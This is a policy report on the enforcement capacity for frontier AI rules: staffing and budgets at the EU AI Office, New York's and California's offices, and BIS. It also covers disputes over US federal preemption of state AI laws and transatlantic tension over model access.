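Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns on AI safety, recommended that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the Commission fills the new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. They would then need another 49 in three years, which is feasible if hiring continues at a similar rate. But the compliance unit also handles parts of the Act unrelated to these models, so the gap is larger than 49. The Act's recent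 amendments widened it further by giving the office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own model.

Money is part of the difficulty. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million the British institute started with. At least two people had left the AI Office for the institute that year. Mint puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and its American equivalent's at $10 million. The British institute can't fine anyone or compel a company to hand over a model, yet it got early access to Anthropic's Mythos, while the EU waited months.

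DIGIT can draw on Department of Financial Services staff who know technology and cybersecurity. WRFA reported in September that more full-time staff would follow, but the state has not said how large the office will become. Large developers pay a share of its costs, so its budget can grow with its work. Its partner, the evaluation centre in Binghamton, has $55 million in funding, more than five times what the state set aside for the law.

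Cal OES is much larger, but it spends most of its money on fires, floods and earthquakes, so its total budget is a poor guide to how many people read reports from AI developers. One of its new staff members, who worked on *Trust but Verify*, has a background in AI policy.

BIS received $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year to enforce export controls on everything from chips to firearms. That was before it had to judge licences for remote access or read monthly reports on chip shipments. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, pointed out that BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. A supplier's questionnaire may indicate that a data centre in Malaysia has no Chinese customers, but someone still has to visit the site to check.

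### The argument over the Commission's pace

Criticism of the AI Office grew in autumn 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and party ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told AFP that the office had nowhere near enough staff for the risks. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab agreed that the office needed far more people and expertise.

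The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the rules "fully fit for purpose". He said they had already made companies give information to regulators, and that they apply from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU market. Mätzler notes that the Commission sent its first requests about three weeks after its powers began, which is quick for any regulator. According to AFP, the Commission had sent more than 30 requests by October, and its two enforcement units had about 71 people.

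Regnier declined to say what the companies had disclosed, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of his defence. Sending a request takes much less work than testing the answer, and a single model evaluation could occupy several specialists for weeks, so the critics' point about staff matters more for the next steps. The Commission could answer some of the criticism without revealing companies' secrets by publishing how many requests it has sent, how many firms replied on time and how many replies it found incomplete.

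### Washington and the states

American developers may also doubt that state officials will keep their powers. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws some federal broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law; only Congress or a court can override one. When a federal law takes a state law's place, lawyers call it preemption.

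Mondaq's briefing describes several likely arguments against state AI laws. One is that bans on biased results force models to give false answers, but this hardly applies to laws about catastrophic risk. Another is that a state burdens interstate trade when its rules effectively govern a model everywhere. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states.

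The remaining argument, that a state violates free speech by making a company publish a safety framework, has a better chance. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech. California could reply that a safety framework contains facts about testing and security, and courts let states require companies to disclose facts more easily than opinions. If California lost, it could probably still make developers send confidential reports to officials, but the public would see less.

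Pressure on a state can weaken its law even without a court judgment. xAI and the Justice Department went to court to challenge Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination. Before any ruling, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law based mainly on notices. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the agency has no such power.

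Congress could settle the matter by overriding state laws, and a bipartisan draft in June proposed doing so for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act would bar "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026)). A developer releasing a model every eight weeks would launch about 19 in that time.

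Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued on the same panel that conflicting state rules cost small businesses most. His objection is fair for rules on age checks or chatbots, which cover thousands of firms, but less convincing for frontier laws, which cover very few companies and copy most of their definitions from one another.

After the November elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, now wants "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Her Republican partner on the bill, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

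If Congress set a floor that states could exceed, someone would have to decide which state laws exceed it. Suppose the federal law gave developers seven days to report an incident but counted model escapes that harm nobody. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter, but its definition of an incident is narrower. A court would have to decide which law protects people more, or let New York keep its deadline and apply the federal definition.

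Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) notes that the election does not cancel the executive order or the task force. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. To override a veto, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and, in a full House, 31 Republican representatives. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that this is a reason for light rules that Trump might sign. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for binding safety frameworks but calls the timing uncertain. Unless a court intervenes, developers should expect the New York and Illinois duties to apply from January.

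The new Congress could change enforcement more easily through the budget. It could fund more BIS officers in Asia or cut funding for the Justice Department's task force, though Trump would still have to sign the spending bill.

### Washington and Brussels

The EU faces American pressure too, and von der Leyen hopes that working with the new Congress will make a global agreement on AI easier (Uuk). Virkkunen has said that the Commission will keep enforcing its rules despite the US government's opposition. It has so far continued to question OpenAI and Anthropic after Trump threatened tariffs. But questions are a small burden on those companies, and the official who spoke to AFP was worried about the Commission's full powers.

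The United States can also limit what the Commission can check. AFP reports that the EU's tests of Mythos came months late, following US export control orders, and the EU official admitted that this could happen again. Anthropic had also held several meetings with the Commission before agreeing to give access, so the orders may explain only part of the delay. If the US government forbids a developer to share its next model and the Commission demands access under Article 92, the developer can't obey both, and the Commission would have to decide whether to fine it for following American law.
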